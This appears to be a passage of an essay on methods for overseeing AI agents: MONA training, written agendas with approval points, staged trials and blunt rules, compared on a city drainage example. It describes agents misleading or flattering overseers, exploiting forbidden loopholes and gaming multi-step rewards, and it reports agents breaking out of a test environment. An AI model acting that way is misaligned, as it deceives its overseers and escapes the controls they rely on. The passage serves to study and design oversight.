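These results are encouraging, but the tests were deliberately simple. Both language-model tasks had only two steps, and the researchers designed all three settings so that a multi-step trick would be rewarded. The researchers also prove that an agent trained with MONA gains nothing by influencing later states or rewards. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step, so MONA doesn't prevent flattery, for instance. MONA also doesn't help if a step is too large for anyone to judge. The multi-step tricks can return if overseers let their approval depend on how things turned out.

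MONA also prevents the system from learning any good strategy whose steps look pointless to the overseer, such as AlphaZero's bishop detour. Suppose an overseer rates the direct move at 0.5 and the detour at 0.3, when the detour is really worth 0.8. A program trained with MONA learns to play the direct move. Further training never corrects the error, because the results of games do not enter the overseer's estimate.

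Long plans are the least likely to be fully approved. If the overseer has an independent 80% chance of seeing the point of each step, it will approve every step of an eight-step plan only about 17% of the time.

Overseers can recover some of these plans by putting more work into each estimate. Farquhar and colleagues suggest letting the agent explain its action first, or using prediction markets or even whole research projects. An explanation might well have won approval for the bishop move, since the grandmaster called it clever as soon as they saw the analysis. But the agent could also use an explanation to talk the overseer into approving something bad.

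The researchers advised against training early 2025 systems this way, because those systems could not do enough harm to justify the loss of performance. That argument has been weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's computers.

### Limits and approval points

Most overseers use a system that somebody else trained. They can't change how it learns, but they can decide what it may do and when it needs approval.

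*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles a professor's correspondence. The agent deals with dozens of messages an hour, so she would gain nothing from it if she had to approve each reply. Instead, before it starts, she writes a "normative agenda" that sets out the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, the values it should weigh when no rule settles the matter, and when it must hand a decision back to her. She later reviews what the agent did and revises the agenda.

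Suppose the agent declines meetings when the professor's calendar is full. Each refusal is reasonable, but after a week she notices that most went to students who wanted supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She had never written down that students should come first, and perhaps had not realised she needed to, but she can add it now.

This approach requires unusually little foresight. The overseer doesn't have to predict the agent's actions, or even have a complete list of what could go wrong, because the agenda improves with each mistake. That is acceptable when the agent misses a meeting, but not when it forwards unpublished manuscripts, the other mistake in the example, because nobody can make the recipients forget them. The method's safety is therefore limited by the worst thing the agent can do between two inspections.

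Baum and colleagues argue for the method on philosophical grounds and do not test it. They acknowledge that an agenda can leave something out, that the software may fail to turn the agenda into working limits, that the agent may not comply and that nobody may read the records. These failures could produce paperwork that only looks like control. Compliance is a concern because many agents took loopholes that their instructions had forbidden. Baum and colleagues say people should not deploy a high-risk system until someone can build it to support this kind of oversight. They also hold that overseers must answer for harm within their responsibilities even when they could not have foreseen it, although they may deserve no blame.

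Approval points cover actions whose review can't wait until the next inspection. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority advises organisations to require human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything else the user has specified. OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, worked on sensitive sites such as email only while the user watched, and refused some risky tasks.

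If an agent takes 200 actions a day and only ten are hard to undo, a reviewer who looks at just those ten has 20 times as long for each. This is probably the easiest remedy for careless approval, but it would not have protected the students, because no single refusal was serious enough to need approval.

Many developers also favour graduated autonomy, in which an agent needs fewer approvals once it has proved reliable. This is reasonable if the agent loses its extra freedom after every upgrade, because its old record is a poor guide to how it will behave afterwards.

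An overseer can divide the plan itself into stages too. Suppose that a plan has a 10% chance of doing damage worth 100 if the city adopts it everywhere at once, so the expected damage is 10. The city instead tries it in one of 20 equal districts, and has an 80% chance of noticing any damage there before going further. The expected damage is then

0.1 × (5 + 0.2 × 95) = 2.4.

If the damage takes longer to appear than the trial lasts, the 80% falls to zero and the expected damage is 10 again.

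The stages are also less useful when turning back is expensive. Aghion and Tirole describe a case in which the agent may start without permission and the principal can pay to stop the project later. The principal then intervenes only when the stakes exceed the cost of stopping. If abandoning a half-built scheme would cost £30 million, the city will put up with any fault that costs less. Approval points should therefore come just before the expensive commitments.

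### Blunt rules for a cleverer opponent

The professor's agent is supposed to work for her, but a regulator often faces systems that work for somebody else. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) considers what central banks should do if AI traders come to understand the banks much better than the banks understand them, which he calls asymmetric understanding. The traders can study every speech and decision a central bank has published, while the bank may be unable to understand how the traders decide.

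Central banks and regulators have spent decades fine-tuning their rules. Brunnermeier argues that this becomes a losing strategy against a cleverer opponent, because every extra detail gives the opponent something to exploit. He recommends simple rules that allow no exceptions. Value-at-risk, a common measure of risk, estimates a loss that a portfolio will exceed only rarely, but not how large those rare losses could be. A trading program told to keep this figure low may take many bets that almost never lose but are ruinous when they do. A plain cap on borrowing would be harder to get round in this way, though it would also stop some sensible trades. Brunnermeier calls such blunt rules a retreat and admits that they penalise good and bad risks alike.

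Vagueness doesn't help either. Central banks have sometimes refused to say whether they would rescue a failing bank, so that nobody could count on a rescue. Brunnermeier expects AI traders to work out any hidden pattern in such decisions. To remain unpredictable, a central bank would have to make truly random choices within announced limits.

He is also sceptical about two popular safeguards. A switch that turns off all AI trading may be unusable once markets depend on it, because human traders couldn't take over the programs' trading. Requiring human approval for large trades has the problem Aghion and Tirole identified, that an approver who can't understand a trade can be held responsible for it without having control over it.

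Brunnermeier's alternative is to keep part of the market separate, with slower and simpler trading that people can manage without AI. This makes the whole market less efficient in normal times, but trading can continue if the AI part fails, and the threat to switch off the AI becomes more credible. It also gives people a reason to keep their skills. He compares the arrangement to the watertight compartments of a ship.

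The paper is openly speculative. Brunnermeier is preparing for a bad scenario, though he thinks the benefits of AI in finance will probably outweigh the risks. But the case for strict rules doesn't depend on his view of finance, since Armstrong and Vickers reach a similar conclusion from a much simpler model.

His advice seems to conflict with that of Baum and colleagues, who want agents to weigh reasons and exceptions rather than just follow a closed list of rules. The better approach depends on how the system handles gaps in its instructions. An agent that tries to act as its overseer would wish can use a subtle instruction well, but one that searches for whatever the wording allows will benefit from the subtlety more than its overseer will. An overseer who isn't sure which kind of agent they have should probably start with blunt rules, because relaxing them later is easier than recovering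 from a loophole.

### One drainage plan under six rules

Suppose a program proposes a drainage scheme that none of a city's engineers had thought of. It would close two pumping stations and let storm water collect in a disused railway tunnel, which would drain overnight. In simulations, the scheme cuts flood damage by 40%. But nobody knows that after two wet winters, water seeping from the tunnel would start to weaken the foundations of nearby buildings.

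| Rule | What the engineers have to know | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only certain kinds of scheme | How to check a scheme against fixed standards | Every accepted scheme meets those standards | Good schemes that fall below the bar |
| Approve only after evidence of safety | Which harms to ask about | Those harms won't happen, if the evidence is sound | Delay, and safe schemes that nobody can prove safe |
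| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | The average harm of ordinary schemes | Expected harm is at most 100 times that average | Nearly all rare discoveries |
| MONA | Whether each step looks useful | Training doesn't reward a step for a later trick | Good schemes with puzzling steps |
| Written agenda with approval points and trials | Their own aims and limits, and which actions are hard to undo | If the limits hold, a person decides before those actions | Time, and any harm that appears between checks |
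| Blunt rule with a fallback | Very little about the scheme | The old system is still there if the new one fails early | Running two systems, even when the new one is fine |

A rule that allows any scheme on city land that cuts simulated flood damage by at least 25% would allow the tunnel, including its flaw. Allowing only pipes and pumps would exclude the flaw but also the 40% improvement.

Engineers who ask for evidence that the scheme won't damage buildings would probably commission a survey of the ground and discover the seepage. They would have to think to ask about buildings, but that is much easier than thinking of the tunnel.

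If one ordinary draft in 5,000 involves storing water in a tunnel, the quantilizer would return such a plan at most 2% of the time. It would usually propose something like larger pipes in well-chosen places. The city would give up part of the improvement and most likely never learn that the tunnel was an option.

Under MONA, the engineers would have to judge whether closing two pumping stations would be a step towards less flooding. They would probably give it a low rating, and the program would learn not to suggest it. If the program's explanation of the tunnel changed their minds, they would unknowingly accept the seepage too, since the program has no information about it either.

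A written agenda would require approval before anyone dismantles a pump, because dismantling one is hard to reverse. The engineers might first divert water into the tunnel during a few small storms. They would see the tunnel fill and drain as predicted and have no reason to stop.

A blunt rule might be that the city can't close a pumping station until its replacement has worked through three winters. The foundations would start to weaken after the second winter, while the pumps were still in place, so the city could go back to using them. But the city would have to pay to run both systems for three years, for this scheme and for every harmless one. The rule would also fail if the seepage took ten winters to do any damage, because the pumps would already be gone.
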